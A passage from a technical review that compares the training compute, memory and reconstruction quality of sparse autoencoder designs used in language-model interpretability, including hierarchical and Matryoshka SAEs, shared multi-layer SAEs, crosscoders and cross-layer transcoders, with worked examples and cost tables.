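| Score and decode children | at most 4k m_low s | 8.2 × 10³ |
| Project back | 2ksd | 2.1 × 10⁶ |
| Decode parents | 2kd | 5.2 × 10⁵ |

The rows after the first add up to less than 0.03% of the total. The encoder scores all the parents on every token but runs only 32 child dictionaries, each of which works with four numbers instead of 8,192. Adding children therefore takes almost no extra compute, and the arithmetic falls by a factor equal to the number of children per parent.

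Unlike a router, this design also reduces parameter memory. An ordinary feature needs 16,384 encoder and decoder weights, while a child feature needs only eight of its own plus a share of its parent's projection matrices. The next table compares the flat dictionary with the two shapes that Muchane and colleagues tested, enlarged to the width of the running example.

| | Flat | 16 children, s = 4 | 64 children, s = 8 |
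|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | none | 1,048,576 | 262,144 |
| Encoder FLOPs per token | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10⁹ |
| With subject model, ten layers (per SAE) | 2.9 × 10¹¹ | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Parameters with optimizer state | 4.4 TB | 1.4 TB | 0.6 TB |

One penalty in the training objective could cancel the saving in arithmetic. Muchane and colleagues penalize overlap between each parent's encoder row and every other parent's decoder column, which in practice prevents dead features. Computing all the overlaps directly takes m_top/B times as much arithmetic as scoring the parents, where B is the number of tokens in a batch. With a million parents and 131,072 tokens, that is about eight times as much. Computing the same penalty through two d-by-d matrices takes 64 times less arithmetic than the direct method. A team could also drop the penalty, which Muchane and colleagues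 do not consider crucial, and use Gao and colleagues' remedy for dead features instead.

### What the Gemma experiment measured

Muchane and colleagues collected one billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B while it processed Wikipedia articles in many languages. They trained on this data for four epochs, with k = 32. The baseline was an ordinary TopK SAE that reconstructed activations about as well as Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs.

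At every dictionary size tested, the H-SAE had lower reconstruction error than an ordinary SAE and did less damage to Gemma's predictions. Muchane and colleagues also report that an H-SAE with 64 children per parent matched a larger ordinary SAE at a quarter of the compute. The paper gives the larger SAE's size as "32" features, apparently a typo for 32,000. If so, a quarter of the compute implies about 8,000 parents and 524,000 children in total.

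This is a real saving for a given error, but a modest one for so many features. The H-SAE had about 16 times as many features and 2.3 times as many parameters as the ordinary SAE it matched. Its children do less for reconstruction than the same number of unrestricted features would. The comparison also favored the H-SAE because it could use 32 parents and 32 children to rebuild each activation, while the ordinary SAE used 32 features. Part of the improvement may come from the extra active features, so an ordinary SAE with k = 64 would have been a useful second baseline.

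Muchane and colleagues did not publish a detailed timing comparison. They note that the H-SAE trained slightly faster than an ordinary SAE, but attribute this to a memory-intensive implementation of the ordinary SAE's remedy for dead features. By their count, that remedy took exactly as much arithmetic as adding the hierarchy. They also needed to read well over 1 GB of stored activations per second to keep eight A100 GPUs busy. An encoder that required less compute would process tokens faster and so need a higher read rate.

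The evidence on interpretability is encouraging but mostly consists of examples. A parent feature for marriage had children for divorce and engagement, and a parent for airports had children for US airports and airport size. In a test using the first letters of words, the H-SAE showed less absorption than the ordinary SAE, and its absorption grew more slowly with width.

Muchane and colleagues also tested for duplicate features across languages. They translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest features on the last token. English and French passages shared an average of 3.8 of the eight features in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the ordinary SAE. French and Spanish passages shared 5.1 in the H-SAE and 4.4 in the ordinary SAE.

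### Concepts with more than one parent

Each child in a tree has one parent, but many concepts belong under several. Muchane and colleagues found a child for Stanford under a parent for the Bay Area. In a text about college admissions, a parent for universities might be among the top 32 while the Bay Area parent is not, and the encoder would then skip the Stanford child. To represent Stanford in both contexts, the dictionary needs a second copy of the child under the university parent. Switch SAEs have the same duplication problem, but a copy here adds only a few weights if the university parent's child space has room for it.

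Bussmann and colleagues found signs of such concepts when they linked general features to specific ones in a series of ordinary SAEs of different sizes. Some specific features were similar enough to several general ones to count as children of each. To keep their diagrams readable, the researchers assigned each of these features only to its closest parent.

*When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) infers from the data whether a feature has no parent, one parent or several. The method accepts a set of parents only if all of them are usually active when the child is, if together they approximate the child's contribution, and if the child still reduces the error beyond what its parents achieve. On a toy problem with known relationships, it recovered every set of parents exactly. The relationships guide training but do not determine which features the encoder scores, and rebuilding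 the whole graph after each round of changes to the dictionary adds compute.

Other recent designs prioritize the quality of the hierarchy over saving compute and memory. In *Digging Deeper* (2026), each child encoder reads the full input instead of a low-dimensional projection, and several children of one parent can be active. In the running example, scoring the children would still take only 8.4 × 10⁶ FLOPs per token, but each child would again need a full-length encoder row and decoder column, so the memory saving would disappear. In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) train a series of SAEs instead of one, together with the links between their features.

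*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds a tree inside a single dictionary and sets a child feature to zero whenever its parent is inactive. As defined in the paper, the encoder computes the child's score before applying this rule, so the design does not reduce arithmetic. On GPT-2 small, with 24,000 features, the Tree SAE explained more variance than an ordinary TopK SAE or a Matryoshka SAE, and its absorption was about as low as the Matryoshka SAE's. It also had many dead features, because a child cannot learn while its parent is inactive. Moving dead children to parents that were active more often during training helped but did not solve the problem.

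Cao and colleagues also show that two features can fire together without being parent and child. One parent feature in their tree responded to time words such as "today" and "morning". A feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired only when this parent did, but on tokens where the parent was barely active. The H-SAE guarantees that children fire only with their parents, so this pattern alone does not show that its hierarchy is meaningful. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, point out that researchers have not agreed on the requirements for a meaningful hierarchy, so these designs are hard to compare.

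### How Matryoshka training works

Bussmann and colleagues and Nabeshima developed Matryoshka SAEs independently and gave them the same name. The method chooses a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m_n, where the last is the full width M. Writing x̂_i for the reconstruction from the first m_i features only, the loss is

L = Σ_i ‖x − x̂_i‖² + α L_aux,

where L_aux is the usual extra objective for dead features. A feature early in the list contributes to almost every term, while a feature near the end contributes only to the last. Training therefore tends to put broad, common concepts first.

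An example with three features, and prefixes of one, two and three features, shows how this discourages absorption. The activation for "Lily" is x = (3, 2, 1), where the coordinates stand for female words, Lily in particular, and the start of a sentence. Only two features may be active. A faithful dictionary has one feature per coordinate, and TopK keeps the first two. In an absorbed dictionary, feature 2 points along (3, 2, 0) and feature 1 is inactive on this token, so feature 3 can also be active. The table gives the squared error of each prefix.

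| Dictionary | First feature | First two | All three | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 5 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Absorbed | 14 | 1 | 0 | 15 |

An ordinary SAE minimizes only the error with all three features, which is lower with absorption. Matryoshka training minimizes the sum of the errors, which is lower for the faithful dictionary. The table also shows the drawback that the faithful dictionary has a higher error when all its features are available.

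The same trade-off appears in real models. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2-2B, using 500 million tokens. They used five prefixes, the shortest with 2,048 features. Their baseline was BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active features per token across a batch instead of the number for each token. With an average of 40 active features, the results were as follows.

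| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed to identify a word's first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAEs were also better at removing one concept without disturbing others. As Bussmann and colleagues widened them from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, nearly all their scores improved or held steady, while those of other designs often fell. Google DeepMind later used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2. Using prefixes at all matters more than how many there are. Three prefixes preserved more of Gemma's prediction quality than five but allowed more absorption, and ten had roughly the opposite effect.

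### Does Matryoshka training save compute?

Matryoshka training does not reduce the compute per training step, because the encoder still computes all M scores. KronSAE's factored encoder works with Matryoshka training, but any compute saved then comes from the factored encoder.

The extra reconstructions need not add much compute either. Bussmann and colleagues' code computes the scores once, then adds each group's contribution to a running total and measures the error after each group. The decoder does the same multiplications as usual, and the only new arithmetic is comparing each prefix's reconstruction with x. Their runs with five prefixes still took about 50% longer, probably because the code splits one large operation into five smaller ones and stores intermediate results. If so, the overhead should shrink in very wide dictionaries, where scoring takes most of the time.

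Matryoshka SAEs need more compute than ordinary SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error. Nabeshima found that they often performed like ordinary SAEs 0.4 times their size, so matching the error would take a dictionary 2.5 times as wide and 2.5 times the encoding arithmetic per token. But part of the ordinary SAE's advantage comes from absorption, the fault that Matryoshka training removes. As the "Lily" example shows, absorption lowers the error for a fixed number of active features.

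The more plausible saving comes from replacing several dictionaries with one. Researchers often train a range of sizes because they do not know in advance which level of detail they will need. Bussmann and colleagues compared a Matryoshka SAE with prefixes of 2,304, 4,608, 9,216, 18,432 and 36,864 features with five separate BatchTopK SAEs of those sizes. The separate SAEs together have 71,424 features, so encoding with all five takes 1.94 times as much arithmetic as encoding with the largest. If Matryoshka training takes 50% longer, the saving shrinks to a factor of 1.3. When each size is double the previous one, the smaller dictionaries together need less arithmetic than the largest, so the saving in encoding stays below a factor of two. The total saving can be larger if a team would otherwise run the subject model again for each dictionary.

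At each size, the separately trained SAE explained more variance than the prefix, although the difference in Gemma's prediction loss narrowed for longer prefixes. Pruning is another way to get several sizes from one run. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (Peter and Søgaard, 2025) found that the importance of features in an ordinary SAE follows a power law, which suggests that a small subset of features contributes much of the SAE's performance.

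A short prefix does save compute after training. Bussmann and colleagues' SAEs then switch to a fixed threshold, so whether a feature fires no longer depends on the other features' scores. Running only the first 2,048 of the 65,536 features takes 1/32 of the encoding arithmetic and gives those features the same values as running the full SAE. This would not work with ordinary TopK, because the full SAE must rank all the scores. A short prefix suits a monitor that looks for broad concepts, but it is little use for finding the rare concepts that justify a very wide dictionary, since those tend to be near the end of the list.

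### Feature hedging

Matryoshka training relies on a small dictionary learning clean general features. Soon after Nabeshima's post, a commenter showed that this fails in a toy model, and *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied the problem in detail. When an SAE has fewer features than the data has concepts, it can lower its error by mixing related concepts into one feature.

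Suppose an SAE has a single feature, and a parent concept along (1, 0) occurs alone three times as often as it occurs with its child, which points along (0, 1). If the feature represents only the parent, it misses the child on a quarter of the tokens, for an average squared error of 0.25. Tilting the feature toward the child, to (0.96, 0.29), reduces the error to 0.17, so training tilts it and it no longer represents the parent alone. This is hedging, which adds part of the child to the parent's encoder row, whereas absorption removes part of the child from that row.

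Chanin and colleagues measured hedging on Gemma 2-2B by adding 64 features to a trained SAE, continuing training, and checking how far the old features moved along the directions of the new ones. They tested widths from 128 to 65,536. Every SAE showed some hedging, but it was much worse at 4,096 features and below. The shortest prefix in Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment had 2,048 features, well within that range. The parent-only loss in the H-SAE could cause hedging too, though its low weight should limit the effect.

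Using more prefixes does not solve the problem. Nabeshima trained the toy model with every possible prefix in every batch and saw the same mixing. One commenter questioned whether the mixing is a fault, because if a parent usually occurs with one of its children, the activations form clusters, and a feature that means "one of these clusters is active" should point somewhere between them. The critic replied that an SAE that cannot recover the known features of a simple toy model gives little reason to trust its results on a language model.

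Chanin and colleagues propose giving shorter prefixes less weight so hedging and absorption partly cancel. They trained SAEs with five prefixes of 128 to 32,768 features and multiplied the weight by a constant factor for each step down in size. A factor of 0.75, which gives the shortest prefix a weight of 0.32, beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several tests, including sparse probing and feature splitting. Larger factors did better on one test of removing unwanted concepts, and Chanin and colleagues could not explain why.

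Bussmann and colleagues had also tried unequal weights and concluded that equal ones were better. But they made each weight proportional to the number of features that the prefix added, which amounts to a factor of about 0.5 for their five prefixes. The two results are compatible if the best factor lies between 0.5 and 1. No single factor can balance every parent and child, because the right balance depends on how often each pair occurs together. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning a separate weight for each feature, but leave this to future work.

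## Can one dictionary serve many layers?

The designs so far reduce the compute needed for a dictionary at one place in the subject model. A full account of the model needs dictionaries at every layer, but the residual stream carries a concept forward from the layer that computes it, so the SAE at each later layer has to learn that concept again. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical case in which three concepts take up 13 entries across the separate SAEs of a few layers.

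Sharing a dictionary across layers removes such repeats, but having fewer entries does not always reduce the arithmetic. The table compares five ways to cover 24 layers of the subject model in the running example (d = 8,192, M = 2²⁴, k = 64). All five use sparse kernels, and every dictionary has 16.8 million features.

| Design | Features in total | Parameters with optimizer state | Encoder FLOPs per token of text | Layers rebuilt per token |
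|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 separate SAEs | 403 million | 106 TB | 6.6 × 10¹² | 24 |
| One SAE applied at all 24 layers | 16.8 million | 4.4 TB | 6.6 × 10¹² | 24 |
| Nine SAEs, each shared by a group of layers | 151 million | 40 TB | 2.5 × 10¹² | 9 |
| One SAE with a router that picks a layer | 16.8 million | 4.4 TB | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| One crosscoder | 16.8 million | 106 TB | 6.6 × 10¹² | 24 |

Every row works out to 2.7 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per reconstructed activation, so none of these designs reduces the compute needed to encode an activation. The two that use less total compute do so by training on fewer activations.

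### One ordinary SAE at every layer

The simplest form of sharing treats the activations from all layers as training examples for a single SAE. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) did this for several small models in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. For the 24-layer Pythia-410M, they used an SAE with 65,536 features and k = 32. It had 134 million parameters, compared with 3.2 billion for 24 separate SAEs. Activations tend to grow from layer to layer, so the training loss divides each error by the variance to keep the later layers from dominating.

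The shared SAE left 8.1% of the variance unexplained on average. Lawson and colleagues compared it with SAEs trained on single layers at every layer but the last, and it did about as well at each one. Sharing one SAE saves memory and leaves far fewer features for people to label, but training it took about as much compute as training 24 single-layer SAEs, because each token supplied 24 training examples instead of one.

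In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) also cut the number of training examples. They divide the L layers into G groups and train one SAE per group. For each token, that SAE receives the activation from one randomly chosen layer of its group, so it trains on no more activations than a single-layer SAE would. If A is the compute for collecting activations and T is the compute for training one SAE, the total falls from A + LT to A + GT.

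To form the groups, they measure the angle between the activations of every pair of layers and repeatedly merge the most similar groups. They then take the largest angular distance within each group, average it over the groups, and choose the smallest number of groups that keeps this average below 0.2. Reconstruction error rose faster once the average passed that threshold. The last layer always gets its own SAE because its activations behave differently.

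| Subject model | Layers | Groups | FLOPs with an SAE per layer | FLOPs with groups | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | 1.34 × 10¹⁸ | 0.77 × 10¹⁸ | 42.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 9 | 4.73 × 10¹⁸ | 2.21 × 10¹⁸ | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 6 | 12.48 × 10¹⁸ | 5.77 × 10¹⁸ | 53.7% |

These are operation counts rather than hours. Grouping raised the unexplained variance by about 1.5 percentage points in all three models, and language models could explain the grouped features about as well as ordinary ones. Grouping also worked better than using the same compute to train a narrower SAE at every layer. On Pythia-410M, the grouped SAEs left 13.8% of the variance unexplained and raised the model's prediction loss by 5.9%, compared with 14.6% and 7.1% for the narrower ones.

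Using nine groups for 24 layers would save about 61% in the running example, because collecting activations is a smaller part of the total when dictionaries are very wide. Larger groups may also work in larger models, since Lawson and colleagues found that adjacent layers become more similar as models grow. Grouping also leaves fewer dictionaries to label, and Ghilardi and colleagues note that automated labelling can cost thousands of dollars.

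A shared dictionary may miss rare concepts. In a group of three layers, a concept that exists at only one layer appears a third as often in the training data as it would for that layer's own SAE. It also competes for dictionary entries with concepts from the other two layers. If rare concepts were missing, the three measures (error, prediction loss and interpretability of randomly chosen features) would barely show it.

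Putting all the layers into one group gave the worst results in these experiments, while Lawson and colleagues had found that a single SAE for all layers worked well. The amount of training data probably explains the difference. Ghilardi and colleagues trained their single SAE on one billion activations in total, while Lawson and colleagues used one billion from each layer and also made their SAE four times as wide relative to the activation.

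### Letting a router choose the layer

RouteSAE (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models*) goes further and encodes only one layer per token. It adds up the activations from the candidate layers and multiplies the sum by a small matrix to get one score per layer. It then multiplies the highest-scoring layer's activation by that layer's softmax probability p, and the SAE encodes and rebuilds the result. A Switch SAE weights the output of its chosen expert in much the same way.

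Adding the router to one ordinary SAE takes almost no extra compute. But the resulting SAE does not replace 24 SAEs, because it explains only one of the 24 activations for each token. If the router picks layer 9, for example, a researcher learns nothing about what layer 5 contributed to an answer.

The training loss also has a weakness. It compares the reconstruction with p times the activation, so the router can lower the loss by assigning a lower probability p to the layer it selects, or by selecting layers that are easy to reconstruct. In practice, the router most often selected layers at both ends of its available range, rather than settling on the shallow layers, which are the easiest to reconstruct.

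On the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 16,384 features, RouteSAE had a normalized error of about 0.18, compared with about 0.15 for a TopK SAE on one layer and about 0.35 for a crosscoder. Shi and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly, because activations from several layers are harder to reconstruct than those from one, and because they had to write their own crosscoder without reference code.

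RouteSAE's main result is that, at k = 64, it produced 22.5% more interpretable features than the baseline SAEs, counting only features that fired strongly in at least four contexts. A version that picked layers at random sometimes produced more than RouteSAE, though its count fell faster as k rose. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from using several layers rather than from choosing well among them.

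### Crosscoders

An ordinary SAE feature has one direction, so a shared SAE can reuse it at another layer only if the subject model keeps the concept in the same direction. A crosscoder drops this requirement by giving each feature a separate encoder row and decoder column for every layer. Writing x_l for the activation at layer l, the version that Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced is:

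z = ReLU(Σ_l W_enc,l x_l + b_enc)

x̂_l = W_dec,l z + b_l

loss = Σ_l ‖x_l − x̂_l‖² + λ Σ_i z_i Σ_l ‖d_i,l‖

Here d_i,l is feature i's decoder column at layer l, and λ scales the sparsity penalty. The encoder sums contributions from all the layers to produce one activation per feature, and the decoder uses these activations to reconstruct every layer.

Suppose a model with two layers and d = 2 represents "French" along (1, 0) at layer 1 and along (0, 1) at layer 2. On a token where French has strength 3, the activations are (3, 0) and (0, 3). A crosscoder feature with encoder rows (½, 0) and (0, ½) gets 1.5 from each layer, for a total of 3. Multiplying its decoder columns, (1, 0) and (0, 1), by 3 reconstructs both activations exactly. A single SAE applied at both layers would need two features to represent French.

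With λ = 1, the sparsity penalty in the example is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, the same as the total for two separate SAEs. Because sharing a feature across layers doesn't lower the penalty, the crosscoder's loss is comparable with the summed losses of separate SAEs. If the penalty instead treated the two columns as one long vector, it would be 3 × √2, or about 4.2, which would favor features that spread across layers.

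In the first equation, the encoder does the work of an ordinary SAE's encoder, 2Md FLOPs, at each of L layers, for a total of 2MdL. Encoding with L separate SAEs of M features each takes the same number of FLOPs. Decoding takes 2kdL FLOPs in both cases if each separate SAE also has k active features. A crosscoder with M features therefore uses as much compute per token as separate SAEs with LM features in total, and it saves compute only if sharing lets M fall below the width that each separate SAE would need.

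This condition is hard to meet. A crosscoder that covers everything the separate SAEs cover must include all the features found at any one layer, so even perfect sharing can only reduce M to the width of one SAE. The next table shows the running example with 24 layers, assuming that each concept appears in the dictionaries of a fixed number of layers.

| Layers that each concept spans | Distinct concepts | Crosscoder's encoder FLOPs per token | Relative to 24 SAEs |
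|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16.8 million | 6.6 × 10¹² | 1 |
| 12 | 34 million | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 2 |
| 6 | 67 million | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 4 |
| 2 | 201 million | 7.9 × 10¹³ | 12 |

A crosscoder would need some other advantage to beat the separate SAEs. It might combine weak evidence from several layers to detect a concept that no single layer's SAE could, or it might avoid unnecessary splits that the separate SAEs make.

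### Crosscoders and separate SAEs at equal compute

Lindsey and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer model, comparing a crosscoder on the whole residual stream with 18 separate SAEs. They varied the number of features and training steps to find the best result for each compute budget. The crosscoder had a much lower loss for the same total number of features, but a higher loss for the same training FLOPs. At large budgets, it needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

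The results come from a preliminary note, but a factor of two is plausible. By the accounting above, and with equal training data, it would mean that concepts span about nine of the 18 layers. Rare concepts might span fewer, and they would hardly affect the loss.

The crosscoder did describe the whole model with far fewer active features than the separate SAEs at the same reconstruction error, if a feature that acts at ten layers counts once instead of ten times. This saves human effort but not computation. For the same encoder arithmetic, someone studying the running example would have 16.8 million features to label instead of 403 million, and would not have to work out which features are the same concept at different layers.

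Researchers can also match features after training separate SAEs. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) pairs features across the layers of Gemma 2 by comparing SAE weights, without running text through the model. It finds that some features persist over several layers, but one-to-one pairing does not work for all of them. Lindsey and colleagues expect such matching to be difficult because two training runs do not produce the same features.

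Restricting each crosscoder feature to a window of neighbouring layers reduces compute because each feature needs fewer encoder rows. Lindsey and colleagues found no window size that gave an unusually good trade-off between compute and loss. As the window widened, the loss moved steadily from the level of separate SAEs to that of the full crosscoder, and a windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller full one that used the same compute.

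### How many features persist?

The answer depends heavily on what counts as the same feature. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) requires a correlation of at least 0.95 between the activations of two features at neighbouring layers. By this standard, more than half the features appear or disappear at each layer, and the share rises to 80% in the later layers. If half survive each layer, the average feature spans only two layers. But the threshold is strict, and differences between training runs would make some persistent features look new. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), by contrast, cites earlier work concluding that most residual-stream features change relatively little across layers.

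Lawson and colleagues applied a single SAE at every layer, which gives a more direct test because the same feature can fire at any layer. Over ten million tokens, most features fired at several layers. On any one token, however, a feature usually fired at only one layer, though the researchers had expected it to switch on and stay on through later layers. The layer at which a feature fired varied only about 1% to 10% as much within a single token as it did over all tokens.

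Drift in the features' directions could explain this. Lindsey and colleagues found that the decoder directions of most crosscoder features were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but still changed substantially, even where the feature remained strong. A shared SAE would then represent one persistent concept with different features at different depths. Lawson and colleagues compared decoder columns and found few duplicates, but this check would miss duplicates whose directions had diverged too far. They also tried to undo the drift with learned transformations that map each layer's activations to the final layer's coordinates. Features still fired mostly at one layer per token, though somewhat less so.

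In the 18-layer model, most features had their largest decoder column at one layer, but many also had sizeable columns at most of the others. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) argue in *fmxcoders* that the sizes of a crosscoder's decoder columns overstate how many layers a feature depends on. They trained crosscoders on eight layers of four models, set the activations of one layer at a time to zero, and measured how much each feature's strength changed. They divided the sum of the eight changes by the largest, which gives 1 for a feature that depends on a single layer and 8 for one that depends equally on all of them. This ratio averaged about 2, compared with over 7 when calculated from the sizes of the decoder columns.

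The two figures are compatible because one describes which layers a feature reads from and the other which layers it writes to. A crosscoder can detect a concept present at all eight layers from the layer where it is clearest, and still reconstruct it at the others. A low score therefore does not show that the concept is confined to two layers, but it does suggest that much of the encoder's computation over all eight contributes little.

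### Crosscoders that read from one layer

A weakly causal crosscoder reduces the encoder's computation from 2MdL to 2Md FLOPs per token for M features, because each feature reads from only one layer. The feature helps reconstruct that layer and all later ones. Cross-layer transcoder features also read from one layer, but they predict MLP outputs.

Lindsey and colleagues found that this design needed three to four times as many features as a full crosscoder to perform equally well. It used training FLOPs slightly more efficiently than the full crosscoder but slightly less efficiently than separate SAEs. However, they counted the decoder's arithmetic as dense, and the decoder does by far most of the arithmetic in this design. They noted that sparse kernels might make the design more efficient than separate SAEs.

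Their figures allow a rough estimate of the gain. With 18 layers, each feature in a weakly causal crosscoder takes one-eighteenth of the encoding arithmetic it would take in a full crosscoder. With three to four times as many features, the weakly causal crosscoder would need 17% to 22% of the full crosscoder's compute. The full crosscoder needed twice the compute of separate SAEs, so the weakly causal one would need about 33% to 44% as much as separate SAEs. The same calculation with dense decoding gives 0.9 to 1.2 times the full crosscoder's compute, close to what Lindsey and colleagues measured, which lends the estimate some support. The estimate assumes equal training data and a dictionary wide enough that encoding takes most of the compute.

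The saving in memory is much smaller. With 24 layers and features spread evenly among them, an average feature has one encoder row and 12.5 decoder columns, compared with one of each in an ordinary SAE. A weakly causal crosscoder with 16.8 million features would take up 30 TB including its optimizer state, while a full crosscoder of the same width would take up 106 TB. But the weakly causal crosscoder would need three to four times as many features, which would cancel the difference.

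Google DeepMind has adopted the design on a small scale. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides separate SAEs for all layers of five Gemma 3 models and supplements them with some multi-layer dictionaries. According to the release notes for one of the models, Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, these include weakly causal crosscoders that cover four layers of the residual stream.

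### Factored crosscoders and other variants

Demou and colleagues blame the poor results of standard crosscoders partly on the independence of the weights at different layers. In their fmxcoders, all the features build their weights from a shared set of components. In the simpler of two versions, the encoder weight for coordinate j, feature i and layer l is

E_jil = Σ_r W_jr U_ir V_lr,

where r runs over R components. They also set whole layers of the input to zero at random during some runs, while still asking for a reconstruction of all eight, so that a feature relying on one layer is penalized. This roughly doubled the number of layers that features depended on, at a small cost in reconstruction.

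The next table gives results without this masking, for dictionaries of 16,384 features. The fmxcoder uses the more flexible version of the factoring and has as many parameters as the standard crosscoder. The probing score measures how well the single best feature identifies a category of text, such as its language or topic.

| | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, GPT-2 small | 92.6% | 87.0% | 93.6% |
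| Variance explained, Pythia-1.4B | 97.8% | 96.9% | 97.8% |
| Variance explained, Gemma 2-2B | 87.0% | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Probing score, Gemma 2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 |

If the SAEs had the same width and sparsity as the crosscoders, encoding with eight SAEs would take as many FLOPs as encoding with one standard crosscoder. In that case, the first two columns are another comparison at equal FLOPs, and the crosscoder loses again. The comparison favors the SAEs, though, because each SAE has 64 active features for its one layer, while the crosscoder has 64 for all eight layers together. The fmxcoder has the same limit as the crosscoder but nearly matches or beats the SAEs.

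At this size, an fmxcoder takes up to 10% longer to train than a standard crosscoder, so it offers better quality for nearly the same training time. Smaller versions are more promising for saving compute. On Pythia-410M, Demou and colleagues reduced the simpler version to one-eighth of the parameters. This raised its error by about 40%, to a level still close to the standard crosscoder's. If the code applies the three factors one after another, encoding takes 2R(dL + M) FLOPs per token instead of 2MdL. With R = 963, as in this smaller version, that is 5.7 times fewer. Nobody has published a timing that tests this, or tried it on a very wide dictionary.

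Other recent work keeps a separate SAE at each layer and tries to reduce the repetition between them. *ReSAE* (2026) fits a regression that predicts one layer's activations from those of an earlier layer, and trains the later SAE only on what the regression leaves unexplained. The regression needs just 500,000 tokens, but the SAEs have 65,536 features, the same number as the ordinary SAEs in the comparison, so training them takes as much arithmetic. A team would save compute only by making the later SAEs narrower. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains each layer's features to predict the sparse features of the next layer, which makes them easier to trace through the model. Training takes about 1.5 times as long as it does for ordinary SAEs.

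## What do cross-layer transcoders cost?

Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A weakly causal crosscoder is similar but reconstructs the residual stream instead. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced CLTs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025) to follow how a model arrives at an answer. A CLT's encoders are no larger than those of ordinary transcoders trained layer by layer, but in a 32-layer model its decoders are 16.5 times as large.

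With m features at each of L layers, a CLT computes

a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l x_l)

ŷ_l = Σ_{j ≤ l} W_dec,j→l a_j

Here x_l is the residual stream at layer l, a_l holds the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ_l is the predicted MLP output. Every pair of layers j ≤ l has its own decoder matrix. Training minimizes

Σ_l ‖y_l − ŷ_l‖² + λ Σ_l Σ_i tanh(c · ‖D_i,l‖ · a_i,l)

where y_l is the true MLP output, D_i,l is all of a feature's decoder columns joined into one long vector, and λ and c are constants. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty roughly counts active features.

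Suppose three successive MLPs each strengthen the subject model's representation of Copenhagen. Per-layer transcoders need three features for this, each activating the next, while a CLT needs one feature at the first layer, with a decoder column for each MLP's output.

Ameisen and colleagues draw these chains as an attribution graph, which covers a single prompt. Its nodes are mainly the prompt's tokens, the active features and the likely outputs, and each edge is the linear effect of one node on another. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the graph from per-layer transcoders contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1.

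### Counting the parameters

In a model with L layers and width d, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with m features per layer has Lmd encoder parameters. A feature has one decoder column for its own layer and one for each later layer, so the decoders have mdL(L + 1)/2 parameters. Per-layer transcoders have Lmd encoder parameters and Lmd decoder parameters. The CLT therefore has (L + 1)/2 times as many decoder parameters and (L + 3)/4 times as many parameters in total, or 8.75 times as many in total for 32 layers.

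The table shows this calculation for a subject model with 32 layers and d = 4,096, the shape of Llama 3.1 8B. Each design has 131,072 features per layer, or 4.2 million in total, and ten features per layer are active on each token.

| | 32 per-layer transcoders | One CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder parameters | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Decoder parameters | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 2.8 × 10¹¹ |
| Parameters with optimizer state | 0.55 TB | 4.8 TB |
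| Training FLOPs per token, dense | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 1.8 × 10¹² |
| Training FLOPs per token, sparse kernels | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Predicted outputs each GPU must exchange per token | 8 KB | 262 KB |

Sparse kernels cut a CLT's arithmetic by a factor of about 50, compared with five or six for an ordinary dictionary, because nearly all of a CLT's dense arithmetic is decoding. The remaining work is scoring the 4.2 million features, which takes the same arithmetic in both designs.

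Moving the decoder weights still takes time. The 320 active features have an average of 16.5 decoder columns each, so decoding one token requires fetching 43 MB of weights, unless tokens in the same batch share features. On a GPU that moves 3 TB per second, the three computations in a training step that involve the decoders would together take about half as long as scoring, although they do only 0.4% as much arithmetic.

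With small batches, the optimizer update takes longer than scoring. Holding a CLT of this size requires at least about 60 GPUs with 80 GB each. On 60 such GPUs, under the earlier sections' assumptions, the update takes about 47 milliseconds, while scoring a batch of 4,096 tokens takes 6.

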